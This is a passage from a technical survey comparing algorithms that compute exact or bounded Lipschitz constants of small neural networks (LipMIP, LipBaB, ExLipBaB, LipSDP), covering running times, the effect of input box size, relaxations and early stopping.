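We can't rank the algorithms from these times because the norms and hardware differ. The LipMIP figures are for the $L_\infty$ norm and the others are for the Euclidean norm. Jordan and Dimakis ran the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to two threads, on a desktop with an eight-core Intel i7-9700K. Bhowmick and colleagues used Google Colab, and Splittgerber used an AMD Ryzen 9 7900X3D with 32 GB of memory.

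One network tested with LipMIP distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s and has 784 inputs but only 60 hidden units. LipMIP's running times on it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds. On ten-input networks of similar size, LipMIP took 39 seconds on average to compute the exact constant over the whole unit cube, and the interval bound was nearly five times that constant.

Running time depends on more than the size of the network. The network that predicts the age of abalone has 32 hidden units, but it took less time than the wine-quality network with 24. Splittgerber suggests that more complicated data produce a function with more pieces. Switching from ReLU to MaxMin doesn't consistently reduce the running time. With MaxMin, the larger wine network took 6 minutes instead of more than 12 hours, perhaps because 24 pairs of units have only $2^{24}$ combinations of states, compared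 with $2^{48}$ for 48 ReLU units. But the abalone network took 6 minutes instead of 21 seconds, and the bicycle-rental network, which has 13 inputs, did not finish within 24 hours.

Exact values also let researchers test other methods. The tightly coupled variant of LipSDP returned 1.30 for the smaller wine network, whose true constant is 1.74, and 5,895 for the bicycle network, whose true constant is 10,802. Neither result is a valid upper bound, which confirms the flaw described in the last section. For the abalone network, the same variant returned 11.22, just above the exact 11.21. For the MaxMin version of that network, a valid semidefinite bound was 8.83, almost twice the exact constant of 4.49.

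Jordan and Dimakis also compared sample-based estimates with the exact constants. The largest slope at 1,000 random points was on average 42% below the true constant for the digit networks and 33% below it for the ten-input networks. CLEVER was 37% too low on the first group and 28% too high on the second, so adding a fixed allowance can't correct its estimates. They also tracked the exact constant of a two-input network during training. A penalty on the squared weights, which people often use to make networks smoother, led to a larger constant than no penalty. The experiment covered only one small network and one artificial dataset, but a loose upper bound could easily have hidden the effect.

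### Why small input sets are easier

ExLipBaB took 79 seconds or less only on global problems with at most 32 hidden units, while LipBaB handled 90 hidden units in that time over a small box. Splittgerber measured the effect of the box directly, using the larger wine network with MaxMin:

| Range of each input | Lipschitz constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| $-0.1$ to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| $-0.2$ to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40.4 s |
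| $-0.4$ to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| $-1$ to 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| all of space | 4.23 | 377 s |

In a small box, the preactivations vary little, so interval propagation can fix many units before the search starts. In the three-unit example with $x_1$ between 1 and 2 and $x_2$ between 1.5 and 2.5, units 1 and 3 always have negative preactivations. Unit 2's preactivation ranges from $-1$ to 3, so only unit 2 is undecided and two patterns remain.

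LipBaB can fix more units as always on or always off than plain interval propagation because it tracks formulas for their outputs. Suppose $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and two units, both always on, output $x+2$ and $x+3$. A later unit subtracts the second output from the first. Interval arithmetic bounds the result between $-3$ and 1, which leaves the unit undecided. LipBaB subtracts the formulas, gets $-1$, and records the unit as off. When a unit is undecided, LipBaB replaces its output with a new symbol.

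The preactivation of a first-layer unit takes every real value over the whole input space, unless all the unit's weights are zero. Interval propagation therefore can't fix any unit with a nonzero weight in that layer as active or inactive, and it passes infinite intervals to the next layer. As a result, LipBaB starts a global computation with every unit undecided. LipMIP can't do a global computation because its constraints need finite values of $l$ and $u$.

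We could give LipMIP a very large box instead. Jordan and Dimakis did this for 5,000 random networks with ten inputs and two hidden layers of ten units, letting each input range from $-1{,}000$ to 1,000. But a large box weakens the linear program that the solver uses for its bounds. When $a$ can be fractional, the constraints $h\ge z$ and $h\le ua$ only require $a\ge z/u$. For $z=1$, this means $a$ must be at least 0.5 when $u=2$, but can be as low as 0.001 when $u=1{,}000$. The program can then treat a unit as almost off even though its preactivation is positive. Because the relaxed pattern is only weakly constrained by the input, the solver has to branch on many more units to make the two consistent.

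Training can also leave fewer units undecided. Tsay penalises wide preactivation intervals and undecided units during training. In Tsay's experiments, this made mixed-integer programs that optimise over a network's output up to 10,000 times faster to solve, with similar accuracy. Tsay did not compute Lipschitz constants, but LipMIP uses the same kind of constraints for its forward pass, so it would probably benefit too.

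### Stopping early

All three algorithms can stop at any time and return a valid upper bound. For LipBaB and ExLipBaB, this is the largest bound among the regions still to be processed. The steepest piece whose states are all known gives a lower bound. In the example, stopping after two splits leaves region 3 with a bound of 3.61 and region 4 with an exact slope of 2.83, so the constant lies between 2.83 and 3.61. With a classification margin of 2, the upper bound certifies a radius of 0.55, compared with 0.71 for the exact constant.

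The user can also set a target ratio between the two bounds. On LipBaB's largest network, the first interval bound was 139.8. The ratio fell below 2 after 19 seconds, when the upper bound was 30.7, and below 1.5 after 26 seconds, when the upper bound was 28.5. Proving the exact value of 19.46 took 79 seconds.

Stopping LipMIP before it finds the exact constant can save most of the running time or almost none. Jordan and Dimakis stopped it at different gaps between its upper bound and the best slope it had found. On networks trained on artificial data, allowing a gap of 100% cut the average time from 60 seconds to 15 and gave a bound 70% too high. On random networks with 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 16 units, LipMIP reached the same gap in 133 seconds and gave a bound 92% too high. Reaching a gap of 10% took 356 seconds, only 7 seconds less than finding the exact constant.
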